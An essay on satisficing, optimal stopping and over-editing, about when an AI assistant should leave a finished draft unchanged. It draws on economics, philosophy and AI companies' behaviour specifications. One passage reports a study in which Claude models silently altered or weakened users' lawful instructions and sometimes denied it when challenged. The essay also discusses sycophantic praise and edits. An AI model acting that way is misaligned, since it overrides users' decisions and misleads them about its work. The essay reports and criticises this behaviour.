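# When an AI assistant should leave finished work alone: satisficing, maximizing and over-editing

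## What "finished", "good enough" and "best" mean when someone asks for improvements

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to improve an essay, a letter or a piece of computer code. Sometimes the work is already good enough for its purpose, and the assistant can either say that it needs no change, which is a *no-change answer*, or alter it anyway. Economists and philosophers have long studied a more general form of this choice, between *maximizing*, which means choosing the highest-scoring option available, and *satisficing*, which means accepting the first option that meets a set standard.

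Suppose a researcher pastes a 200-word abstract for a grant application into an AI assistant and writes "please improve this". The funder allows 200 words and asks for the question, the method and the expected result, in terms that a panel of non-specialists can follow. The abstract meets these requirements, and its facts and grammar are correct. The panel would surely like some other 200-word abstract a little better, but whether that is a reason to change this one depends on what the researcher wants, which isn't clear from the request.

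### Simon's satisficer

Standard economic theory in the 1950s described a maximizer, someone who knows the options, can rank every outcome and picks the top one. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, saw no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations in choices of any complexity. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed a much cruder scoring rule, under which an outcome is either satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0). A man selling his house might treat any price of 15,000 dollars or more as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory. Simon called that boundary the *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology. When options come up one at a time, the chooser takes the first that reaches it.

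The word "satisficing" followed in 1956, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of work on the idea. The survey reduces Simon's procedure to three steps: a person sets an aspiration level, searches until an option meets it, and, if none does within a fixed period, adjusts the level and searches again.

Satisficing can take far less effort than searching for the best option. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. A sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly 10<sup>24</sup> variations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100.

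One objection is that any sensible seller prefers 25,000 dollars to 16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often arrive in sequence, so the seller must accept or refuse the first before seeing the second. He also noted that money above the threshold may matter so little to some sellers that a two-valued score fairly approximates their preferences.

On Simon's account, the aspiration level also changes, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. An author who can get ten competent versions of a paragraph in a minute would therefore tend to develop higher standards. A draft that seemed finished may no longer seem so once the assistant offers alternatives, even if the draft is the same.

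*On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) formally distinguishes satisficing from optimizing in games where every move has a cost. Optimizing means computing the best cost a player can guarantee, while satisficing means deciding whether the player can keep the cost on the right side of a given threshold. The paper's example is a device that must work within its battery life. A plan that uses as little battery as possible may fail at something else the device has to do. Similarly, an abstract edited to read as smoothly as possible could lose a qualification that the researcher needed. The paper also found that checking a threshold with an adapted search for the optimum saved no computation, whereas a method designed for the threshold did.

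### Two readings of satisficing

A seller who stops at a good enough price may be maximizing after all, once the cost and risk of further search are counted. Simon himself showed in an appendix to the 1955 paper that the best acceptance price for any given day equals the price the seller can expect if he refuses that day's offer and chooses as well as possible on the remaining days.

Suppose a seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, and must take the third if he refuses the first two. The third offer averages 15,000, so on the second day he should accept anything above that. Half the time he then sells, at an average of 17,500, and half the time he waits for the third offer. He can therefore expect an average of 16,250 if he refuses the first offer, so on the first day he should accept anything above 16,250. He takes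 the first offer above a threshold, as a satisficer does, but he sets each day's threshold to maximize his expected price.

The difficulty, Simon pointed out, is that the calculation needs almost complete information about the offers likely on every later day. A real seller starts high and adjusts as offers come in. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) allowed that aspiration levels that adapt in this way might in the long run give the same results as optimal search, but he thought it more important that people could actually carry out the procedure. According to the survey by Artinger and colleagues, satisficing typically falls short of optimization when the odds are known, but simple satisficing rules can match or beat elaborate methods when nobody can list the possible outcomes. The grant abstract looks like the second kind of case, since nobody knows the probabilities of a panel's reactions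 to every rewording.

Even when a satisficer and an optimizer stop at the same option, they stop for different reasons. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992) distinguishes them by their stopping rules. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimizer continues down the line until the food or the time runs out, then takes the best meal seen. A subtler optimizer also considers the cost of further search and stops when *P* × *G* − *C* falls below zero, where *P* is the chance of finding something better, *G* is the gain from finding it and *C* is the cost of searching. The satisficer only has to judge that the option in hand is good enough, without estimating any of these three numbers.

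The other reading is that people can simply be content with what they have. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, describes a house seller who asks a satisfactory price although he could try for more. He does so because that price is enough for him, not because he is anxious about losing the sale or so rich that more money would mean nothing to him. In another example, someone who has had a good lunch, and is neither hungry nor full, turns down a free snack he knows he would enjoy. In a third, a fairy-tale character granted one wish asks for enough money to live comfortably, and sticks to it when asked whether he would like more. These last two examples go further than the economists do, because both people turn down something better that they could have just by accepting it. Simon's satisficer only stops searching, and he still picks the best of any satisfactory options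 already in front of him.

Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to knowingly choose the worse option. Schmidtz argues that it can't. If offers of 200,000 and 210,000 dollars arrive together, he says, the lower one being satisfactory is no reason to choose it over the higher one, which is satisfactory too.

On the first reading, an assistant should leave the grant abstract alone if another version would probably bring less than it costs, and the cost includes the researcher's time in rereading 200 words to check that no claim has shifted. On the second, it could leave the abstract alone even with a slightly smoother version ready and free. Most of the case for restraint can rest on the first reading, because somebody always has to check a rewrite. The second has a complication of its own here. Slote's characters are modest on their own behalf, whereas an assistant works for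 someone else, so the contentment that counts is the researcher's. (Designers of artificial agents use "satisficer" in a related sense, for a system that aims at a set level of utility instead of the maximum, as the discussion forum LessWrong defines it.)

### Finished for what purpose, and by whose standard

Simon allowed each quality of an option to have its own minimum when the qualities can't be combined into a single score, as with the salary, climate and prestige of a job. The option is satisfactory if it reaches every minimum. Likewise, a draft is *finished* for a given purpose when it meets every part of the standard its author set. The researcher's abstract is finished for a grant panel but might be quite unfinished as the opening of a newspaper article. "Good enough" means the same as "finished". "Best" compares the draft with every alternative, so a draft can be finished and still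 be far from the best.

Users seldom state their standard, so an assistant has to infer it, largely from the wording of the request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, says requests should be interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, it says someone who asks for an essay's flow to be improved probably doesn't want its content changed. It also asks Claude to consider standards that users would never think to mention, such as keeping a program in the language it is already written in.

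A request to "proofread" covers spelling, grammar, punctuation and typing slips. An abstract with none of these errors is finished under that request, even if its second sentence is dull. A request to "polish" also covers word choice and rhythm, so the assistant can rewrite the dull sentence but should keep the claims and their order. These are conventions of ordinary language, and people differ over borderline cases. An author who asked only for proofreading may still be glad to hear that a date is wrong.

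Someone who asks an assistant to "fix this bug" in a program assumes that something is broken. The request is met once the faulty behaviour is gone and everything else works as before. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily to fix them. The same distinction between reporting and changing applies to prose. An assistant can return the abstract unchanged and mention that one phrase may puzzle a non-specialist, which leaves the decision to the researcher. Someone who asks "Any thoughts?" mainly wants a judgment, so an unrequested rewrite is the wrong kind of reply, while "this is ready to send" may be a complete one.

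"Improve" is the hardest of these requests to interpret. It doesn't specify what to improve or when to stop, and it seems to imply that the work could be better. A researcher who submits an abstract with "please improve this" may mean "make it as good as you can" or "fix whatever would hurt my chances". If they mean the second, a sound abstract needs no edits.

### Two errors and an oversized repair

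Once the purpose and standard are fixed, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the work needs a change and whether the assistant makes one.

| | The assistant changes the work | The assistant leaves the work alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The work needs a change** | Repair, if the change removes the fault | Missed fix |
| **The work needs no change** | Needless edit | Correct no-change answer |

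A *needless edit* is a change to work that needed none. Replacing "we will test whether" with "this project seeks to investigate whether" in the researcher's abstract is a needless edit, and it uses two more of the 200 words. A *missed fix* is a real fault left in place. If the abstract had given a sample of 400 patients in one sentence and 40 in another, replying that it was ready to send would have been a missed fix. The two errors correspond to the false alarm and the missed case in medical screening, and it is easy to avoid either one completely by ignoring the other. An assistant that always answers "no change needed" never makes a needless edit, but it misses every fault.

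The table leaves out the size of a change. Suppose the abstract contains one misspelt word, and the assistant corrects it but also rewrites four sentences. The outcome belongs in the top left cell because the work needed a change and the assistant fixed the fault, yet the researcher now has four unfamiliar sentences to check. This is an *oversized edit*, a change that fixes a real fault but alters more than the fix requires. *Over-editing* covers both needless and oversized edits. An assistant can also combine errors. If it rewrites the four sentences but leaves the misspelling, it has missed a fix and made needless edits.

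### How assistants learn, and what a reasoning budget is

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then shape its behaviour in two main ways. In *preference comparisons*, people or other models pick the better of two replies to the same request, and training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. In *reinforcement learning on scored tasks*, the model attempts problems that a computer can mark, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to high marks. Both methods rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

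In Simon's terms, a pass-or-fail test has a two-valued pay-off, so once a program passes, further tidying can't raise its score. A preference comparison has no such limit, because the judge might always have preferred another reply.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the *reasoning budget* is the limit on how much they can write. A larger budget lets the model check the abstract against the funder's rules, but it also lets the model draft five alternatives. In Schmidtz's account of house-hunting, a buyer can limit how long to look or decide how good a house must be before they stop looking. A reasoning budget is the first kind of limit. It doesn't set an aspiration level, so a model with plenty of budget left still needs another basis for judging that the abstract is finished.

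## Should an assistant ever say that a draft needs no change?

The case for giving a no-change answer to the researcher who wrote "please improve this" has four premises:

1. A request to improve something serves a purpose beyond its literal words.
2. For some drafts, every change the assistant could make will probably cost more than it gains, counting the author's time to review it, the loss of the author's voice and the risk of new errors.
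3. The assistant can recognize such drafts well enough.
4. Telling the author so is honest and useful.

If all four premises hold, the best reply to a request for improvement is sometimes that the draft needs none. This doesn't imply that such drafts are common. Someone who accepts the first two premises and doubts the third could think that no-change answers are right in principle but that current assistants should rarely give them.

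### The author asked for changes

A researcher who asks for improvements to a grant abstract wants the panel to fund the project, and wants changes only because they might help. A reply can therefore serve the request without changing a word, which is enough to establish premise 1.

A critic could answer that the researcher asked for changes and is entitled to them. The abstract belongs to the researcher, who may have reasons the assistant doesn't know about, such as a supervisor who found the tone flat. An assistant that declares the abstract finished seems to substitute its judgment for the researcher's.

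The critic is right that the decision belongs to the researcher. If the researcher reads "this is ready to send" and replies "change it anyway", the assistant should write a new version and take the second request as evidence that the draft falls short of some standard the researcher hadn't mentioned. But the researcher still decides when the assistant gives its opinion first, since one short message can overrule it. The objection is stronger against an assistant that keeps arguing, or one that changes three words and presents the result as its best effort.

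### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and to understand people's intentions, while remaining faithful to them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new Spec in which OpenAI criticizes models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. OpenAI also criticizes a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it undermines people's agency. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they have already changed their mind. By the same reasoning, an assistant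 that suspects the researcher would be happiest leaving the abstract alone should say so and let the researcher choose.

The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a more specific rule for tasks that "transform" a text, such as translating it or changing its format. The assistant was to change only what it had been asked to change. In conversation, it could also tell the user that other changes were warranted. If the output went straight into another program, the assistant was to follow the instruction without comment, so the closest it could come to saying that no change was needed would be to return the text unchanged. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them philosophically and practically similar. One difference is that users can now explicitly override the rule that tells the model to limit side effects, which OpenAI did not previously allow.

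Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives an example closer to the researcher's request, in which an essay's author wants better flow and probably doesn't want new content. The example limits the kind of edit Claude should make but leaves open whether it should make any. The constitution also lists standards of good professional work for Claude to meet, including staying within the scope of the task, giving honest opinions instead of what people want to hear, and flagging a plan that seems mistaken while respecting the other person's decision. A human editor who met those standards could tell a client that a page was ready.

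Both companies want their assistants to serve the purpose behind a request, as premise 1 states. But none of these passages settles what to do when a user asks an assistant to improve a sound draft, because "improve" doesn't specify the change as an instruction to translate or reformat does. The passages also describe what the companies aim for, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

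### Something can always be improved

Premise 2 looks false to anyone who has reread their own published work, because there is always something to improve.

The premise allows for that. It concerns the changes this assistant can propose, judged in advance by their likely benefits and drawbacks. Suppose the assistant suggests replacing "patients who stopped treatment early" with "patients who discontinued treatment". The change saves one word but sounds a little stiffer to a non-specialist, so the likely benefit is close to nothing. The researcher would still have to decide whether both phrases cover the same patients, and co-authors who approved the old wording may want to see the new one.

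Other changes carry larger risks. An assistant that changes "is associated with" to "leads to" makes the sentence livelier and possibly false. The loss of voice is harder to measure. If the researcher writes bluntly and the assistant smooths the abstract, it may no longer match the rest of the application.

A very small edit, such as one comma, takes only seconds to check, but it also improves the draft very little, and the researcher must still find it, reread the sentence and replace the file. That might be worth the trouble for a page that a million people will read, but it probably isn't for an abstract that goes to a dozen panel members. So premise 2 depends on the stakes as well as on the quality of the draft, and it's plausible for some drafts but not true of all good ones.

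Rejecting an edit takes effort, because the researcher has to read it first. This weakens the objection that the assistant might as well offer edits, since the researcher can avoid all these drawbacks by rejecting them. The objection would hold if rejecting an edit took no effort, because the offer then couldn't leave the researcher worse off. In 2025 OpenAI listed generating text among a model's possible side effects, since it may use up the user's time and money. Software that highlights each change reduces the effort of review but doesn't remove it. Some coding tools also have a setting that applies the assistant's changes directly to the user's file, so a user who wants to reject one has to find it first.

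People can't reject a change they don't know about. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models together did it on 5.8%, and the highest rate among them was 13.8%, for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The gap was widest in legal work, at 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the rest. AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of these changes over four turns of conversation. Claude admitted in 75.4% of these cases that it had substituted its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

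Under Anthropic's constitution, passing off a watered-down result as the real thing is a form of dishonesty, so these overrides fall short of the company's own standard. Most of AlShikh's tasks called for new documents, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often assistants make unannounced changes to a finished draft. But they're a good reason for the researcher to compare an edited abstract with the original line by line, which takes effort that the objection left out.

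### Why "good enough" isn't reason enough

A simpler argument would be that the abstract is good enough, and that this is sufficient reason for an assistant to leave it alone, regardless of the drawbacks of editing it. Moral philosophers have debated a similar claim since the 1980s.

Michael Slote and Philip Pettit took opposite sides in a 1984 symposium called *Satisficing Consequentialism*. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is, and most consequentialists require the best outcome available. Slote argued that an act can be right if its outcome is good enough, even when the person could have produced a better one. He imagined a hotel manager who finds a poor family stranded outside in a broken-down car. She gives them a free cabin for the night, picking the first one on her list that is large enough and in good repair, without looking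 for the best. Most people would think she had acted well.

Pettit accepted that satisficing can save time and trouble. He objected, as Schmidtz later did, to knowingly taking the worse option when the better one would take no extra time or trouble. If the manager had the keys to two cabins in her hand, she would need some reason for giving the family the worse one beyond its being good enough.

Ben Bradley raised a different problem in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). He argued that each of the several versions of the view he considered permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose the family is already asleep in the best cabin. A rule that requires only a good enough outcome would let the manager wake them and move them to an adequate cabin for no reason. Some defenders had tried to rule out such cases by permitting less than the best only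 when the best would require a sacrifice from the person acting, but Bradley argued that this fails too.

Bradley's objection is the more damaging one for editing. Suppose the researcher's abstract deserves 80 points out of 100 and the standard is 70. An assistant that replaces it with a version worth 72 has still delivered a good enough abstract. A rule that requires only a good enough abstract therefore permits this needless edit as well as leaving the draft alone. The assistant needs a reason to prefer the existing draft, and the drawbacks in premise 2 provide one.

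The argument therefore needs the first reading of satisficing, on which stopping makes sense because continuing would take too much effort. The aspiration level is still a useful shortcut, but reaching it is only good evidence that further changes aren't worth the effort. If the assistant notices a plainly better opening sentence, it should still mention it. Slote's contented characters are relevant because a user may be like them. If a researcher says "that's good enough for me", that settles the question for the assistant, whether or not Pettit would call the choice rational.

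### Judging a draft by an unstated standard

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four, because the assistant often doesn't know the author's standard. Last year's panel may have complained about vague methods, or this may be a first attempt that the researcher would happily see rewritten from scratch.

The assistant usually knows something, though, and here it has the funder's rules on length, content and readership. For everything else, OpenAI told its models in 2025 to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. If the assistant says only "this needs no change", it claims more than it can know. It can instead say which standard the draft meets, as in "This covers what the funder asks for, and a non-specialist could follow it", which the researcher can check, whatever else they may want.

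Not knowing the researcher's standard is also a doubtful reason to edit, because an assistant that can't tell what the researcher wants can't tell whether a rewrite brings the abstract closer to it. The critic may answer that the researcher will judge the rewrite, but then the researcher has to evaluate the assistant's guess.

Even when the assistant knows the standard, it has to notice when a draft falls short. It can make a needless edit or miss a fault, and one error can do much more harm than the other. A needless edit to the abstract wastes a few minutes, but if the assistant overlooks two sample sizes that contradict each other, the researcher may lose the grant. In 2025, OpenAI ranked a confident wrong answer below a hedged wrong one, and both below no answer. By that ranking, confidently calling a faulty abstract "ready to send" is about the worst reply the assistant can give. In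 a birthday message to a friend, however, a missed comma does no harm, while a rewrite might make the message sound as if someone else had written it.

How well an assistant must recognize finished work therefore depends on the job. Program code offers the clearest tests of this ability, because a computer can often confirm whether there was a fault to fix. Some faults can't be detected from the draft alone, however capable the assistant is. For example, no assistant can tell from the abstract whether its sample size matches the one in the full application, and a careful assistant that recommended no change would say that it couldn't check this.

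### Laziness and flattery

"No change needed" is the reply that takes an assistant the least effort, and the words alone don't show whether it read the draft carefully. The effort saved must also be the researcher's, since premise 2 doesn't include the assistant's effort.

An assistant that might be suspected of laziness can report what it checked. It might say that the abstract is 200 words long, that the first sentence states the question and the last one the expected result, and that the figures agree with each other. The researcher can confirm all of that in a minute. A list like this doesn't prove that the assistant read the draft well, but it lets the researcher find out if any of the assistant's claims are false.

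*Sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear, is a more serious worry, and "it's perfect" is the obvious example. OpenAI gave a similar example in 2025, in which a user asks for an opinion on a one-sentence definition of the electoral college, the body that formally elects the American president, and adds that it seems "kind of bad". One sample reply calls the definition great and says "I wouldn't change a thing". OpenAI labels this sycophantic, but the reply disagrees with the user, so its fault must be empty praise. OpenAI also rejects, as unconstructive, a reply that agrees the definition is lacking. The reply it approves calls the definition accurate and short, and so probably good for a quick explanation. It then lists what a fuller version could include and asks whether the user needs more detail. For someone who wants a quick explanation, that is close to a no-change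 answer, and it avoids flattery by saying what the definition is good for.

Another of OpenAI's examples gives less support for leaving a draft alone. A user shares a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room and asks what the assistant thinks. OpenAI faults a reply that only praises the poem, because it doesn't mention the departure from the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The approved reply mentions the pattern, says that departing from it is fine in a modern haiku, and suggests adding a sensory detail. This is good advice for a poet who wants feedback, but a model that learned from many such examples to always include a suggestion would look for one even in a finished abstract.

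An assistant can be sycophantic by making edits as well as by saying that a draft needs no change. Someone who writes "please improve this" expects improvements, and a page full of changes may please them more than hearing that there is little to do.

A better check is whether the assistant would give the same verdict if the author felt differently about the draft. A researcher might say that they spent a month on a 200-word abstract and love it, or that they think it's dreadful, but the text is the same. An assistant that calls it ready in the first case and finds six problems in the second is responding to the researcher's feelings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a related default in the revised Model Spec. People can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one just because it thinks they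 would like to hear it.

Presenting a needless edit as an improvement is misleading, because it implies that something was wrong with the original sentence. A researcher writing in a second language may well believe this and trust their next draft less. Hearing "Your third sentence is fine" would be useful to that person, but an assistant that always finds something to change can't say it.

### Between a rewrite and a no-change answer

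Many of these objections are somewhat weaker when the assistant has more than two possible replies. For instance, it can report what it notices without editing. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks the assistant to add type labels, which state what kind of data each variable holds, to a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function uses 0 as its starting minimum, so it wrongly returns 0 for a list of positive numbers. The approved reply adds the labels, leaves the bug in place, explains it and suggests a correction.

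For the grant abstract, the assistant might report only that the panel would understand "drop-out" more easily than "attrition". The researcher then has one word to think about instead of 200. Such a reply suits a sound draft with one or two doubtful spots. It would be a nuisance for a draft with thirty typing errors, because the researcher would have to correct each one by hand.

The assistant could also separate necessary changes from optional ones. If the abstract did contain the two sample sizes, the assistant would list that under necessary changes, as a question, because it can't know which figure is right. It would list a smoother opening sentence as optional, outside the draft. A researcher with ten minutes before the deadline could then deal with the necessary changes and ignore the rest. AlShikh similarly argues that a model should either write what the user requested or clearly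 separate any suggested changes from the main draft.

This only works if the assistant is strict about which changes are necessary. For the sound abstract, the list of necessary changes should be empty, but an assistant that has learned to look thorough may fill it with matters of taste. The optional list needs a limit too, because twenty suggestions can take longer to read than a rewrite.

Or the assistant could ask which standard applies. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user wants code rewritten to be "more efficient", and the assistant asks whether that means a faster program or one that needs less memory. The question is worth asking because the answer could change the work. For the abstract, the assistant could ask, "Has someone found a problem with this, or do you want a last check before you submit it?" If someone has found a problem, the assistant would rewrite the abstract, but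 if the user only wants a last check, it may well need no change.

But a question adds an extra exchange for the researcher, and OpenAI warned in the same document that trivial questions waste people's time. It wanted the assistant to attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the task was too unclear. In this case the funder's rules already cover most of what the assistant would ask, so it can give its verdict and state its assumption: "Judged by the funder's rules, this is ready to send. If a colleague thought some part was weak, I can work on that part if you tell me which it is."

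## When one more revision is expected to make things worse

The case for leaving a sound draft alone depends mainly on premise 2, that another change would probably do more harm than good. Mathematicians call decisions like this *optimal stopping* problems. Someone, like Simon's house seller, can either stop and take what they have or continue and risk ending up worse off. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies the same mathematics to *self-refinement*, a loop in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own output.

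### The value of one more revision

Give a draft a score *x* from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible. If the assistant stops, the user gets a payoff *g*(*x*), which is what a draft of that quality is worth. If it revises, the user pays a cost *c* and the draft gets a new score *x*′, which nobody knows beforehand. The value of having a draft with score *x* is then

*V*(*x*) = max{ *g*(*x*), −*c* + E[*V*(*x*′)] }

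where E stands for the average over the possible new scores. Stopping now is worth *g*(*x*). The other term is the value of paying for a revision and then choosing again, as well as possible, between stopping and continuing. The assistant should stop as soon as stopping is worth at least as much as continuing.

Hammar and colleagues ran three low-cost models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1) on 50 programming tasks. A program scored zero if it failed its tests, and otherwise scored higher the less time and memory it used. Each model revised its programs for ten rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first three or four. Each round added between a quarter of a cent and one cent to the cost. Weak programs gained more from a revision than strong ones.

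The expected gain from a revision falls as the score rises, but the cost stays the same, so the two are equal at a single score. The assistant should revise only while the work scores below that threshold. Hammar and colleagues proved that the same threshold is best however many rounds remain. It works like Simon's aspiration level, except that it is calculated from gains and costs, and it rises when quality matters more relative to money.

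They then tried the rule on 50 other tasks, with four different weights on quality. It gave a better average result after costs than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four weights. The best fixed number changed with the weight, so a limit that suits a throwaway script would stop work too early on a program that thousands of people will run.

Returns from revision don't always diminish. *GameAnything* (2026) tested models that build playable games and reports that the first round of revision gained 0.8 points for Qwen3.8-Flash and 1.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, neither clearly different from zero. After three rounds the gains were 14.8 and 7.6 points, so anyone who judged further revision by the first round would have stopped too soon. Even so, starting with the better model was a better use of money than revising, since DeepSeek's first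 attempt scored 51.4 points for $0.26, while Qwen reached only 50.0 after three rounds, at $1.90 per task.

Hammar and colleagues also assume that the loop keeps the best version so far. If a revision makes a program slower, the loop discards it and the score doesn't change, so a bad revision wastes a cent but does no damage. This protection is missing when an assistant edits a file directly or a user pastes the new version over the old.

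### Keeping the better version or replacing the draft

The difference is large even in a simple case. Suppose a revision of the grant abstract raises its score, *x*, by 0.10 with probability 1 − *x* and otherwise lowers it by 0.10. A weak abstract at 0.2 improves 80% of the time, and a strong one at 0.9 only 10%. The payoff is the score minus 0.02 for each revision.

If the researcher keeps the better version, a failed revision loses only the 0.02. The expected net gain is 0.10 × (1 − *x*) − 0.02, which reaches zero at *x* = 0.8. If the revision replaces the draft, the expected net gain is 0.10 × (1 − *x*) − 0.10 × *x* − 0.02, which reaches zero at *x* = 0.4.

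| Score of the draft | Expected net gain if the better version is kept | Expected net gain if the revision replaces the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| 0.4 | +0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

An abstract at 0.6 is therefore worth revising if the original stays available and worth leaving alone if it doesn't.

If revising takes no time or effort and the better version is kept, the expected gain is 0.10 × (1 − *x*). This is positive for any imperfect draft, so there is never a reason to stop revising one. An assistant that ignores the researcher's time is in roughly this position, and so is a researcher who assumes the assistant's suggestions take no time or effort to review.

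These calculations look only one revision ahead. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, explains that with a limited number of rounds, this gives the best possible rule if, once it calls for stopping, it would call for stopping in every later round too. The threshold of 0.8 passes this test, because a score that can't fall will never drop back below it. The threshold of 0.4 fails, because a bad revision can take the draft down to 0.3, where another revision is worth making. With two revisions available, continuing from 0.4 is worth 0.408 and stopping is worth 0.400. With no limit on rounds, the threshold rises to 0.5. So 0.4 is the right threshold for someone who will ask for one revision and use whatever comes back.

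Keeping the original matters because a revision starts from the previous draft and carries its damage forward. The house seller doesn't need to keep earlier offers open, because each offer is independent of the last and a low one doesn't hurt his chances the next day. Suppose his offers fall anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, each costs him 200 dollars in advertising, and he has no deadline. By the formula in another of Ferguson's chapters, *Applications. Markov Models*, he should take the first offer of 18,000 dollars or more, whether or not earlier offers stay open.

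When answers are simply right or wrong, replacing them with revised versions changes accuracy by (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*, according to Zhang (2026) in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Here *a* is the share of answers that were right to begin with, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy stays the same when *a* equals *r* / (*r* + *h*) and falls when *a* is higher.

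Two of Meta's older models show how much starting accuracy matters. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B broke 19.1% of its right answers and repaired 35.0% of its wrong ones, so its break-even level was about 65%. It started well below that, at 17.4%, and gained 25.5 points. On yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B broke 5.4% of its right answers and also repaired 35.0% of its wrong ones, for a break-even level of about 87%. Although it broke a smaller share of its right answers than the 8B model, it lost 1.1 points because it started at 89.3% and had few wrong answers to repair.

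*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the two rates stay the same from round to round for each question. If they do, repeated revision moves accuracy towards the break-even level, whether it starts above or below it. Something similar happened in practice in *SEPAL* (2026), where a team of models revised its answers over four rounds using a critic's comments. The first round brought 89.2% of the total gain. The next three rounds increased the share of repaired answers by 1.29 percentage points and the share of broken ones by 0.89, so newly broken answers cancelled more than two thirds of the new repairs.

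### When the judge makes mistakes

Keeping the better version prevents these losses if someone can tell which version is better. Even a rough judge can help. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that when every rewrite replaced the one before, a model's ninth answer beat its sixth only 40% of the time. When a judge had to approve each rewrite, the answers improved consistently. But a judge can also approve bad edits, and most of the edits available for a finished draft may be bad.

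Suppose the true gains from possible edits to a finished abstract follow a bell curve, with an average of −1 on some scale of quality and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. A judge estimates the gain from each edit, and its errors also follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4.

The judge scores one edit +3, which is 4 points above the average of −1. The standard deviation is 2 for true gains and 4 for the judge's errors, so only 2² / (2² + 4²), or one fifth, of the variation in scores reflects real differences between edits. The best estimate of this edit's true gain is therefore the average plus a fifth of the 4-point difference, or −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. Despite its high score, the edit is expected to make the work slightly worse.

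The same thing happens on average. About 31% of these edits are real improvements, but the judge gives 41% of them a positive score. The judge scores that 41% at +3.2 on average, while their true average is about −0.15. An assistant that accepts every edit with a positive score will record steady progress while the abstract slowly gets worse.

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are unbiased overall. This happens because an option can score highest through a lucky error as well as by being good. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect, the *optimizer's curse*, for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, gives an example with three options that are all worth nothing. The highest of the three estimates will, on average, be 0.85 standard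 deviations of the estimation error above zero. With thirty options, the figure is about 2.

Trying more edits widens the gap between the estimated and true gains, though it can still improve the result. If the assistant writes four edits to the finished abstract and picks the one the judge scores highest, the estimated gain averages +3.6 points and the true gain about −0.1. With sixteen edits, the estimated gain averages +6.9 and the true gain +0.6, so the chosen edit helps slightly, but the judge overstates the gain by more than 6 points.

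Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one already knew about options of that kind, as in the calculation above. Readers of the LessWrong post objected that it's often unclear where this prior knowledge should come from. Others pointed out that the correction usually leaves the ranking unchanged, because it lowers all equally uncertain estimates in the same way. Editing is an exception, because leaving the draft alone has a known gain of exactly zero, which the correction doesn't lower. One reader described a similar choice among ten boxes of coins. One box, like the draft left alone, had a known value, since its mark of 50 was accurate. The marks on the other nine could be wrong by up to 19. The highest of those marks was 60, but all nine boxes held 45 coins.

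Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, turn this into a rule for accepting edits. The measured gain should exceed −μ × *e*² / *s*², where μ is the average true gain, *s* is the standard deviation of the true gain, and *e* is the standard deviation of the judge's error. For the abstract, the threshold is 1 × 16 / 4 = 4, so the assistant should accept only edits whose gain the judge scores above +4.

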